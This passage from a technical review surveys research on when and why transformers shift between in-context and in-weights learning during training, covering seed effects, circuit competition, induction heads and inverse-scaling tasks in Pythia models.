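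The theories also differ on how much the random initial weights matter. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the wait for ICL depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small differences between seeds can determine whether a model acquires ICL. They trained about 250 models with different seeds near the critical number of items. Some acquired ICL fairly early and others never did, with few in between. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no term for the seed, so it predicts the same mixture of strategies for runs that differ only in seed. Carroll and colleagues started all their main models from the same initial weights, so their results can't show whether the detour through ridge depends on the seed.

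## Is the order the same across tasks, seeds, architectures and data orderings?

The order in which strategies take over depends on the task. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained the same kind of small transformer on two tasks. In-context learning (ICL) dominated first and in-weights learning (IWL) took over later in one task, and the order was reversed in the other.

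### Labels and sine waves

Ku and colleagues took their hypothesis from evolutionary biology. A water flea grows a protective helmet if it detects chemicals from a predator, while a genetically identical flea that doesn't detect them grows no helmet. This flexibility is useful when the surroundings change often and the chemicals are a reliable sign of danger. If the surroundings stay the same for many generations, natural selection can fix the right trait in the genes, and the animal no longer needs the sign. Ku and colleagues compare ICL to the flexible response and IWL to the fixed trait.

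They therefore varied two properties of the training data. Cue reliability is how well the examples in a prompt indicate the correct answer. Environmental stability is how little the task changes from one training step to the next.

In the labelling task, each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters has the label 0 or 1. The model sees two labelled drawings, one of them from the query's class, and has to label the query. Each label in the context is correct with probability ρ, which sets the cue reliability. The true labels can also change during training. Each one stays the same from one step to the next with probability γ, and the stability is

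α = 2γ − 1

The labels never change when α is 1, but when α is 0 every label has an even chance of changing at every step, so memorizing labels is useless.

In the other task, the model sees ten points on a sine wave, *y* = *A* sin(*x* + φ), and predicts the height of the wave somewhere else. Ku and colleagues lowered the cue reliability by adding random noise to the ten points. The height of the wave, *A*, and its position, φ, change at every training step:

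new value = α × (old value) + (1 − α) × (random value)

To find out which strategy dominated, they tested the model on prompts whose examples came from a different task than the one it was currently training on. The context then pointed to one answer and the weights to another. The ICL preference score compares the model's error against each answer:

ICL preference = *E*<sub>IWL</sub> / (*E*<sub>ICL</sub> + *E*<sub>IWL</sub>)

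*E*<sub>ICL</sub> is the error measured against the answer that fits the context, and *E*<sub>IWL</sub> is the error against the answer from the current training task. If these are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, so the output mostly follows the context. Like the swapped-label test, the score measures dominance.

Ku and colleagues trained models with 273 combinations of settings and three seeds for each, for a total of 819 runs. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. By the end, models generally relied on IWL if the task was stable, and on ICL if the task kept changing and the cues were reliable.

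The two tasks showed opposite orders during training. In the labelling task with fixed labels (α = 1), models relied on ICL early and gradually shifted to IWL. In the sine task (α = 0.8), they relied on IWL early and shifted to ICL later, especially when noise was low. Ku and colleagues report averages over the three seeds, which could hide a seed that followed a different order.

### How far the opposite orders go

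In the labelling task, models trained with perfect cues (ρ = 1) still strongly preferred ICL at the end of training, even though the labels never changed. The full shift to IWL must therefore come from runs in which some context labels were wrong. If ρ is 0.9, for example, copying gives the correct label 90 per cent of the time, while a model that has memorized the fixed labels can be right every time. IWL had a much smaller advantage in the 2023 experiments on fading, where every context label was correct.

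The runs with perfect cues may also have been too short to show fading. Each run used 6.4 million sequences, while the standard model in the 2023 study trained on at least 16 million before its ICL began to decline.

In the sine task, early reliance on IWL may require less learning than it appears to. The rule that makes the task more stable also makes the waves more alike, because each new value is an average of old ones. The variance of *A* and φ is multiplied by (1 − α) / (1 + α), which is one ninth when α is 0.8, so their standard deviation is a third of its value at α = 0. A model can then predict fairly well by learning a single average wave.

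This does not remove the reversal, because the weights still determined the output before the context did. But "IWL first" can mean that the model has learned a rough average, whereas the later IWL in the labelling task involves memorizing more than a thousand separate labels.

### Which strategy is cheaper to learn

Ku and colleagues explain the opposite orders by how hard each strategy is to learn. In the labelling task, ICL only needs a way to match the query to one of two drawings, while IWL needs a label for every character. In the sine task, IWL can start with one wave, while ICL has to fit a curve to ten points. They argue that models adopt the easier strategy first, then switch to the other if it works better in the long run.

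They measured the cost as the prequential codelength, which is the total loss on a series of examples when the model predicts each one before learning from it:

codelength = −Σ log *P*(correct answer to example *t*, after training on examples 1 to *t* − 1)

Suppose one learner gives the correct answers to three examples in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its codelength is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. A slower learner that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a codelength of 1.90. Both start by guessing, but the faster learner has a shorter codelength because it gives the later correct answers higher probabilities.

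To measure ICL alone, Ku and colleagues used perfect cues and a task that changed completely at every step. To measure IWL alone, they kept the task fixed and made the context useless or very noisy. They added up the loss over all 50,000 steps, using squared error for sine waves because it rises and falls with the codelength. In each task, the strategy with the lower total loss was the one that came first, ICL in the labelling task and IWL in the sine task.

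Two matches alone are weak evidence, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Measuring the strategies separately also ignores whether learning one makes the other easier to learn. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that training stalled on data that only ICL could solve, yet ICL appeared early when the model trained on ordinary data. ICL's codelength on the ICL-only data would have been high, so this method would probably have predicted the wrong order for their model.

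A better test is to directly change the difficulty of in-weights learning (IWL). Ku and colleagues made IWL easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100. If characters are drawn at random one at a time, it takes about 12,900 draws on average to see all 1,623, but about 520 to see all 100. With 100 characters, the model started with IWL, at a preference for in-context learning (ICL) below 0.2, and later switched to ICL.

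This shows that how hard IWL is to learn can determine which strategy comes first. But the model in the comparison run, with 1,623 characters, preferred ICL throughout, so the experiment did not reverse a shift from ICL to IWL. Both runs used ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.999, so the cues were good and the labels changed slowly.

The late switch to ICL could also be due to the falling learning rate, rather than the long-run quality of the two strategies. At this stability, each label changes about once every 2,000 steps, so a model that relies on memory has to keep relearning labels, and it does so more slowly as the learning rate falls. A run with a constant learning rate would test this.

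IWL also came first when Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to predict the second token of a pair. A common token usually has the same partner, just as "Turing" might often follow "Alan", but sometimes the context gives it a different one. Rare tokens have no fixed partner, so the model can only find their partners in the context.

The model needs to adjust its weights in only one direction to learn the usual partners, but it needs three parts to build an induction head. IWL was nearly complete before those three parts had grown much. It then slowed ICL down by removing errors that ICL would otherwise have learned from. Musat and colleagues proved that, with IWL in place, the training signal for ICL is multiplied by approximately

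*f*<sub>r</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>r</sub>) × *f*<sub>v</sub>

where *f*<sub>r</sub> is the share of rare tokens and *f*<sub>v</sub> is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 0.1, the signal falls to 0.19 of its original strength. Burstiness works in the other direction. In long contexts, showing the relevant pair twice instead of once roughly doubles the signal.

The order in which strategies appear and the order in which they dominate therefore both differ between tasks. In the token-pair task, the strategy with fewer parts came first, which fits Ku and colleagues' explanation.

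### Different routes from different seeds

How much the seed matters depends on the setting. When Singh and colleagues repeated their two-layer labelling experiment with a few seeds, ICL always appeared and then gave way to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid of ICL and IWL. Changing the initial weights shifted the timing, but changing the seed used to generate and order the data made almost no difference.

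Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found much larger effects near a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on Park and colleagues' Markov-chain task. A model can either infer from the context or retrieve memorized chains, and it can do each using unigrams or bigrams, which gives four algorithms. The number of training chains determined which algorithms the model used and in what order.

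| Training chains | Order of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| Above about 7,000 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains with different seeds. Some moved to bigram inference early in training, others still had not after 50,000 steps, and very few fell in between. So the seed determined whether a model went through a phase of predicting new chains well. With enough training, both groups should end at bigram retrieval, and a test at the end would not show whether a model had gone through that phase.

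The split resembles the one that Nguyen and Reddy found in their labelling task, and Gibson and colleagues explain it in a similar way, as a race between circuits. They describe the model's output as a mixture:

output = ϑ × (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − ϑ) × (prediction of circuit B)

Training raises ϑ if circuit A predicts better than circuit B. Each circuit also receives training signal in proportion to its share of the output, so when ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit A receives nine times as much signal as circuit B. A small early lead therefore grows, and the leading circuit can win even if the other would have been better in the end.

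They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the model learned each circuit. To slow bigram inference, they weakened the training signal for first-layer attention to the previous symbol, without altering how the model calculates its output. The model then needed about twice as many chains before it used bigram inference. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by giving a later part of the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from. This raised the number of chains needed about tenfold.

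Both results are good evidence for the race, because each intervention acted on one side of it and moved the threshold in the predicted direction. The experiments used four seeds. The results also show that the order depends on more than the task and the data. For example, with 150 training chains, an ordinary model would usually go through bigram inference, but one with the slower circuit would probably skip it.

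Between the two thresholds, bigram inference, the general solution, appears and later fades. It lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1 / (7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains. By this formula, it would last about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues expect it to be permanent above 7,000, because the network cannot store and retrieve that many chains.

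The upper threshold is an extrapolation. Training loss was still falling slowly in runs with many chains, so a longer run might still show memorization. A separate estimate of the threshold, based on the share of chains that models had memorized, was closer to 5,000.

Even where the order is the same, the circuits can change in different ways. In the labelling task, CIWL reuses the second layer of the ICL circuit, and the first layer changes. In the Markov-chain task, the first layer still attends to the previous symbol after the model moves from bigram inference to bigram retrieval, but the second layer switches from matching to averaging information from the whole sequence. An MLP then uses this average to retrieve the right chain. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by moving the average from one sequence into another, which made the model's predictions follow the first sequence's chain.

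### Three ways to build the same ability

Initial weights can also determine which circuit performs ICL, without changing when ICL appears relative to IWL. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so this model can build one from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

They varied the starting size of two weights, one in the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the other in the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Near certain values, small changes in these weights changed which circuit won. To win, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both weights to start large, not just its own.

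Musat and colleagues suggest this is because some circuits share parts. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 both use a previous-token head in layer 1, so they help each other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. If it starts strong, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so that the one in layers 1 and 2 wins. Twelve training runs with different seeds appear to support this account.

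All three circuits perform ICL, so the experiment does not test whether ICL comes before IWL. But it does mean that two models can acquire the same abilities in the same order and still have different circuits. A claim about which heads form first could therefore be true of only one model, even if both go through the same stages in behaviour.

### Changing the order of the data

The order of the training data matters if it gives one strategy time to develop before the other becomes useful. Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences that CIWL could solve but ICL could not. They then took checkpoints from this run and continued training each on ordinary bursty data.

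Models trained from the early checkpoints developed ICL for a time and then returned to CIWL, while those trained from the late checkpoints kept using CIWL and never developed ICL. All of these models had the same architecture and finished training on the same kind of data, so the difference must come from how far CIWL had developed before the switch. The checkpoints came from a single CIWL-only run, so they do not show how much the cut-off would vary between seeds.

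The CIWL-only run was a stronger change than reshuffling the examples, which had almost no effect in the ordinary experiment. Random orders all give the model a similar mixture of sequences throughout training, whereas the CIWL-only run included no sequences that rewarded copying until CIWL was well under way. Developers who train a model on one kind of data and then another could therefore remove a temporary phase unintentionally, though this experiment covers only a small labelling model.

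### Changes to the network

Small changes to the architecture can also remove the ICL phase. In their two-layer transformer without MLPs, Singh and colleagues saw ICL emerge when the model learned its own codes for the position of each input item, but not when they used either of two standard alternatives. They suspect that the alternatives make previous-token heads harder to learn in such a small network, since larger models develop ICL without learned position codes.

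Adding MLPs barely changed the model's behavior with 12,800 classes and 20 drawings per class. With only five drawings per class, ICL rose, faded and then returned, but it did not return in the corresponding model without MLPs. Singh and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which strategy the small models with MLPs would settle on, and used the simpler model for their main analysis. ICL's return shows that even a clear decline need not be the last change.

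Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, found that the network that processes the images can also matter. When they increased its output from 64 to 512 numbers, ICL almost disappeared and IWL improved greatly. They reduced the output back to 64 numbers before it reached the transformer, so the transformer was no larger. Their explanation is that a more detailed description of the query lets the model identify the character without the context.

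Chen and colleagues also found more ICL and less IWL with 12 layers than with four, whereas the 2023 study found no consistent effect of depth. The studies measured different things, since Chen and colleagues compared models after 100,000 steps and the 2023 study followed the rise and fall of ICL over millions of steps.

### Resetting what the model has stored

Erasing stored associations during training can also change the order. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dual Process Learning* to preserve what they call structural ICL, the ability to use context even when a token is new. A reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before. A model with structural ICL can do something similar when random numbers replace a word's embedding.

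They first looked for this ability in checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the model's internal representations. They then tested it on sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of the noun and adjective. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

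They also swapped the words, as in "The happy is dog", so that position suggests one part of speech and the familiar word suggests the other. Over training, the representations shifted from reflecting the position to reflecting the word. The results are averages over three seeds, so they support a general trend from context to stored knowledge but do not show whether each model followed it.

Anand and colleagues found the same loss of structural ICL in a smaller artificial language with 10,000 words. It happened with every distribution of word frequencies they tried, but in most cases the models still used context somewhat for familiar words. Whether ICL has faded can therefore depend on how unfamiliar the test items are. A penalty on large weights did not preserve structural ICL, although a similar penalty had preserved ordinary ICL in the 2023 labelling experiments.

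Their remedy builds on active forgetting, which resets the embeddings to random values during training. Since the model keeps losing what it has stored about individual words, it has to go on using the context. With active forgetting, structural ICL lasted and the preference for IWL disappeared.

To keep both strategies, Anand and colleagues developed temporary forgetting, in which the resets continue for only a limited number of steps. The resulting models used IWL for common words and ICL for rare ones, and they handled unseen words almost perfectly. Changing the number of steps with resets roughly controlled the balance between the two strategies. Resetting the embeddings prevented structural ICL from fading, which is fairly direct evidence that it fades because the model comes to depend on the information stored in them.

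The method may work best where embeddings hold most of what the model has memorized. On Omniglot, Chen and colleagues found that a version of the method and a penalty on large weights both did worse than an ordinary transformer at combining ICL and IWL.

### Separating the context from the query

Chen and colleagues instead changed the architecture. They argue that ICL and IWL conflict because an ordinary transformer uses the same representation for the query and the context. Query representations grouped by character in models with strong IWL, but separated by the label the context gave the character in models with strong ICL. Few models were good at both ICL and IWL.

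Their design, called CoQE, has one network that describes the query and another that reads the context. For each class, it also stores a list of numbers that represents the class. If a class appears in the context, the context network replaces the stored list with one based on the examples. The model then scores each label by multiplying the matching numbers in the query's list and the label's list and adding the results:

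score = (*q*₁ × *c*₁) + (*q*₂ × *c*₂) + …

The stored lists can still provide the answer when the query is absent from the context (IWL), and the replaced lists can provide it when the context gives familiar characters new labels (ICL).

In the labelling task, CoQE's accuracy on the ICL test rose quickly, dipped between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and then recovered while IWL remained strong. This order differs from ordinary fading, where the decline continues. Separating the two kinds of information was not enough to produce this result. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the output scores during training, because otherwise the lists based on the context stopped responding to the context.

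| Starting level of noise | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

Guessing scores 50 per cent on the ICL test, so without noise, IWL had almost completely replaced ICL. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on the stored lists with a separate loss term, which directly rewards IWL. The result shows that one model can have both abilities, but it does not isolate the shared representation as the cause of their conflict. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, too few to rule out a later decline.

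On classes made from the embeddings of three Llama language models, CoQE scored between 65 and 80 per cent on the ICL test, while an ordinary transformer stayed at chance. CoQE's IWL accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary transformer's in all three cases.

### What changed the order

In these experiments, IWL dominated before ICL most clearly in Ku and colleagues' runs with sine waves and with 100 characters. Most other experimental changes removed a phase, prolonged it or changed when it began.

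| What researchers changed | Runs | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Task: labels or sine waves | 3 seeds per setting | No. ICL dominated first with labels, and IWL with sine waves |
| Number of characters: 1,623 or 100 | 3 seeds per setting | No. ICL dominated throughout with 1,623, but IWL came first with 100 |
| Seed in the two-layer labelling model | A few | Yes, with differences in timing |
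| Seed with 94 Markov chains | 64 | No. Some models used bigram inference early, and others never did in 50,000 steps |
| Learning speed of one circuit, with Markov chains | 4 seeds | The number of chains needed for bigram inference rose about twofold or tenfold |
| Initial weights in a three-layer model | 12 seeds, plus a range of starting values | Not tested, because all the competing circuits perform ICL |
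| CIWL-only data before bursty data | 1 initial run, continued from several checkpoints | ICL appeared and faded from early checkpoints, but never appeared from late ones |
| MLPs added, with 5 drawings per class | 1 setting | No. ICL faded and then returned |
| Embeddings reset during training | Several word distributions | No. Structural ICL lasted instead of fading |
| Context and query separated, with added noise | Several data settings | No. ICL dipped and then recovered alongside IWL |

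## Do abilities and circuits also fade in language models?

Few-shot ICL seems to keep improving during ordinary language-model training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested eight public checkpoints from each of seven Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task and a new item to answer. Accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000 and kept rising gradually until training ended at step 143,000.

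In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented fading ICL in a large language model, and Yin and Steinhardt's curves show no sign of it. The closest exception is the loss of structural ICL, a narrow ability to handle completely unfamiliar tokens, in the MultiBERTs. A model could lose this ability while getting better at few-shot tasks with ordinary words.

Some in-context learning could also fade while few-shot accuracy rises. Suppose the ten examples pair words with their opposites. The model has to infer the task from the examples, but it gets the opposite of "hot" from its weights. Its accuracy can therefore rise because its weights store more opposites, even if it gets no better at learning new pairings. The swapped-label test avoids this problem because its examples contradict what the model has stored. Running a version of that test on the same checkpoints would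 be a better check for fading.

### Why language models may keep in-context learning

Singh and colleagues suggest that weight decay, along with the many rare words and uneven frequencies of natural text, may help language models keep ICL. They cite an earlier finding that weight decay improves language models only late in training, which may be when ICL would otherwise decline. The link to ICL is speculative, since weight decay could improve a model in other ways.

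Developers may also select for ICL without meaning to. Singh and colleagues note that developers typically include few-shot tasks in the tests they use to choose training settings. A model whose ICL faded would do badly on those tests, so developers would probably reject the settings that produced it.

Language models also see much less repetition than the labelling models, which saw each drawing many thousands of times. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) reports that the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens from a dataset of the same size. They therefore saw most passages about once, though famous quotations and well-known facts recur in many passages. If repetition drives fading, as Bryan Chan and colleagues' theory predicts, a language model should first stop following its context where the context contradicts something the model saw very often in training.

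Another, simpler reason is that training on text continues to reward ICL, however much the model has memorized. In the labelling task, a model could eventually answer every training query from memory, but new documents keep introducing names and facts that appear nowhere else, which a language model can predict only from the context.

### Dismantled, repurposed or masked

When an ability or circuit seems to disappear, at least three things could have happened. The structure behind it may have been dismantled, so the weights no longer carry out the computation. It may have been repurposed, so the same head or layer now does a different job. Or it may be masked, so it still works but another part of the network has more influence on the output.

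The score falls in all three cases, so testing the output alone can't distinguish them. Researchers can learn more by changing the network or looking inside it.

| Test | Dismantled | Repurposed | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the old component | Little effect | A different ability suffers | Little effect while the competitor dominates |
| Switch off the competitor | The old ability stays absent | The old ability stays absent | The old ability returns |
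| Look for the old information with a probe | Absent | Usually absent | Present |
| Retrain briefly on the old task | Slow recovery | Often fast recovery | Fast recovery |

Ablation means switching off a component. Researchers usually replace a head's output with zeros or with its average output, then measure what the model can no longer do. The test in the second row of the table is the most direct one for masking, but researchers must know which component is the competitor.

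A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. Kendiukhov warns that a successful probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Researchers can test whether a component plays a causal role with activation patching. They copy the component's state from a run where the model is right into a run where it is wrong, and check whether the answer changes.

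*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that at step 512 of training, a probe reading the internal state of the largest of the seven Pythia models could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or a plural verb, while the model's own choice of verb was at or below chance. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, the model's choices had improved on simple sentences, but a gap between the probe and the model remained to the end of training on sentences with relative clauses. The internal state contained information that the model had not yet learned to express. If an ability is masked, the probe should still succeed after the model's answers have got worse.

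Brief retraining measures how quickly an ability comes back. The baseline should be a checkpoint from before the ability first appeared, since any trained network may learn faster than a randomly initialized one. Even with this baseline, fast recovery could result from either masking or repurposing. In the small labelling model, for example, ICL was still quick to learn when the second layer came from a checkpoint saved after ICL had faded.

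### Induction heads that change function

The best candidates for repurposing in language models are attention heads that begin as induction heads and later become function-vector (FV) heads. FV heads supply function vectors, which are lists of numbers that each summarize a task, such as "give the opposite". If researchers add a function vector to a model's internal state, the model can often do the task without any examples.

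Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a series of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task:

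FV score = (probability of the correct answer after the replacement) − (probability before it)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.35, for instance, the score is 0.15.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and FV heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became FV heads had early induction scores comparable to those of ordinary induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from FV heads to induction heads.

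The induction heads persisted as a group. The average induction score of the top 2 per cent of heads rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Some individual heads stopped looking like induction heads while others continued to act as them, and few-shot accuracy kept rising. So a circuit can change substantially without any loss of the ability it supports.

Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads from fully trained models to test which ones mattered at the end of training. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed FV heads and kept the top induction heads. But in models above about 345 million parameters, induction heads had a larger effect than FV heads on ICL in the broader sense of better prediction later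 in a text, so an induction head that contributes little to few-shot tasks can still be useful to the model.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the heads that change. One is that induction is an early version of the FV mechanism, which replaces it because it works better. The other is that the heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is split between the two. They favour the first, partly because removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. This evidence is indirect because the removed heads aren't strong induction heads at the end of training, and removing them doesn't test what the changing heads can still do.

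Repurposing is the more likely explanation, but the induction score measures only where a head attends. A better test would switch off the changing heads at an early and a late checkpoint and measure how well the model continues a repeated random sequence. If switching them off hurts performance at the early checkpoint but not the late one, the heads have stopped doing induction, whereas if it hurts performance at both, they still do induction and have gained another function.

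### What a small language model leaves behind

Hoogland and colleagues write that structures "form and re-form" inside a network during training. Their language model has two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters. There is good evidence that structures form in it, but much weaker evidence that any of them dissolve.

Around step 900, the model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies in the training text, within 0.3 nats of the best possible match (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). The predictions then moved away from these frequencies as the model learned common phrases, until about step 6,500, and built its induction circuit between steps 6,500 and 17,000.

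This reversal doesn't mean that the model forgot the bigrams, because the score compares the model's whole output with the bigram frequencies. If the model keeps the frequencies but adjusts them using earlier words, the match gets worse. Masking is therefore the simplest explanation. Researchers could check by stopping a late checkpoint from attending to anything except the current token. If its predictions went back to the bigram frequencies, the old solution would still be there.

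The second reversal is in the weights. A composition score measures how strongly a second-layer head's weights line up with a first-layer head's output. The future induction heads began to line up with the future previous-token heads before either showed its characteristic attention pattern. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads dropped. This is closer to dismantling, because connections in the network weakened. But the score doesn't show whether those connections ever affected a prediction, so the model may never have used them.

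Hoogland and colleagues also report that the model's complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient (LLC), fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. They suspect that interactions between heads are involved but have not identified the cause. The drop could mean that the model lost a structure or that it learned a simpler way to do the same thing.

The paper's other model, which does linear regression, shows a clearer loss. From about step 40,000, it got worse at regression on unusually large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones. During the same period, many of the weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the model's internal numbers before the output, went to zero. This is good evidence of dismantling, but it is less certain that the dismantling caused the loss of ability, because the two changes are linked only by their timing.

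### The fit to human reading times

Language models also become better and then worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Researchers usually test this with a word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word. People generally read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Researchers fit one statistical model of reading times with surprisal and one without it, then use the difference in log-likelihood to measure how much surprisal improves the fit.

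For Pythia models, this fit peaks after about 2 billion training tokens, or roughly step 1,000, and then declines while the training loss keeps falling. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) argue that the peak coincides with the rapid appearance of specialized attention heads, including induction heads and heads that link grammatically related words. Earlier researchers had suggested instead that the key factor was the number of tokens.

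To separate the two explanations, they trained small models with different batch sizes, so that the specialized heads appeared after different numbers of tokens. The peak moved with the heads in three of four reading-time datasets; the exception was MECO, which has known errors. This is good evidence that the peak is not fixed at 2 billion tokens.

It is harder to show that the heads cause the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time at several checkpoints and compared the change in fit with how specialized the head was. In the smallest Pythia model, after 2 billion tokens, removing a stronger induction head tended to improve the fit to one dataset more, with a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads. But in their own small models, the relationship tended to be the opposite. They report that none of their 200 correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the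 number of tests. That is puzzling, since a correlation that strong across 48 heads normally would be, but the conflicting directions are reason enough to doubt a general effect.

A model with one attention layer, which can't form an induction circuit, also began to decline, but a model with no attention layers showed no decline at that point. So induction heads can't be the whole explanation, though some kind of attention may be necessary.

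Aoyama and Wilcox then added a penalty to the loss to discourage specialized heads throughout training. When they penalized attention between grammatically related words, the final fit was generally better than in an ordinary model. On one dataset, the fit leveled off with a weak penalty and kept improving with a stronger one. Penalizing the copying pattern of induction heads had mixed results, and on MECO it made the final fit worse at both strengths. The decline continued somewhat in many of the models. These experiments changed the training itself, so they are better evidence than the coincidence in timing, but they don't isolate a single cause.

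No study here shows that a human-like circuit was dismantled. Masking seems more likely. Earlier work cited by Aoyama and Wilcox found that restricting a trained model's context improved its fit to reading times. If seeing fewer words is enough to make the model's predictions more human-like, some of the earlier behaviour must still be available. The fit may also decline because the model's predictions have improved. Larger models predict rare words and names better than human readers do, which lowers the fit.

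### Tasks that get worse with more training

Michaelov and Bergen tested eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 12 tasks at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so the results can't show how common such declines are. The largest model got worse on eight of the 12 tasks. On five of them, the decline appeared across model sizes and was steeper in larger models.

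| Task | What the model has to do | A possible reason for the decline |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (two versions) | Prefer true statements to common misconceptions | It has learned the misconceptions |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word, as instructed | The stored quotation overrides the instruction |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern, as instructed | The pattern overrides the instruction |
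| Hindsight Neglect | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which wise bets always won | It judges by the result, as the examples suggest |

Memo Trap resembles the swapped-label test. In one prompt, the model is instructed to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" rather than the familiar "fonder". With more training, models got worse at following the instruction. We would expect this if memorized text starts to override context first where that text is very familiar. However, the prompt gives an instruction rather than examples, so the result is not a loss of ICL in the sense used here.

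The declines on two of the other tasks could instead mean that the model relies more on patterns in its context. A model that fails Pattern Match Suppression continues a pattern in its context too readily. One that fails Hindsight Neglect may have learned too well from examples in which the outcome always matched the quality of the bet. Together, the results don't support a general shift from relying on context to relying on weights.

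The TruthfulQA results may not involve any lost ability. A model that has never learned a misconception has no learned tendency to choose it, so it can score higher than a model that has learned more of what people commonly say. A falling score is evidence of fading only if the earlier score reflected an ability.

The Resisting Correction task is the closest example of a model losing the ability to copy. The prompt gives two examples of repeating a sentence exactly, then a sentence with a mistake in it, such as a wrong word in a famous quotation. The model has to repeat the sentence without correcting the mistake. Accuracy across all the models rose with training, but the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best at first and then got worse fairly suddenly.

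Michaelov and Bergen measured only the models' answers, so their results can't establish what happened inside the models. Training probably didn't dismantle the copying circuits, because few-shot accuracy rose throughout training in the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, which did not include the largest one. Masking is a more plausible explanation for both Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. If it is correct, finding the components that supply the familiar wording and switching them off should bring back the instructed answer.

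Some declines are temporary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks the accuracy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It fell below chance early in training and then recovered. The loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000.

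A score below chance means that the model systematically favored the wrong name. As the paper's title suggests, a model that has learned to copy repeated names but hasn't yet learned to suppress them would choose "John". The newly acquired copying habit would then be masking the model's ability to choose the right name. A researcher who stopped at the low point could easily have mistaken this for a permanent loss.

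### How many seeds show the same reversal?

The evidence from language models is weakest on whether the findings hold across random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues trained their small language model with five seeds. The first four stages appeared in every run, and in three of the five runs the final stage split into two more. But they identified the stages from the complexity curve, so this doesn't show that the connections between particular heads weaken in every run. The regression model had the same five stages in all five runs.

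Yin and Steinhardt's result holds across seven Pythia models, and Aoyama and Wilcox varied model size and batch size. Michaelov and Bergen used one run for each model size and warn that individual models may be peculiar. Agreement across sizes makes an accident less likely, but these models learned from much the same text. A reversal found at only one size, such as the decline on Resisting Correction, is much less secure.

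Michaelov and Bergen report that the organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which supplied 10 of the 12 tasks, found broadly similar trends in Anthropic models of comparable size. Those models had up to 52 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. On Resisting Correction, only the largest began to get worse. This suggests that the decline in the largest Pythia model was not peculiar to one run, although the decline began at a different model size.

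The PolyPythias models, which include ten seeds per size, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could check whether induction heads become FV heads in every run, and whether runs in which the specialized heads appear later also reach their best fit to reading times later.

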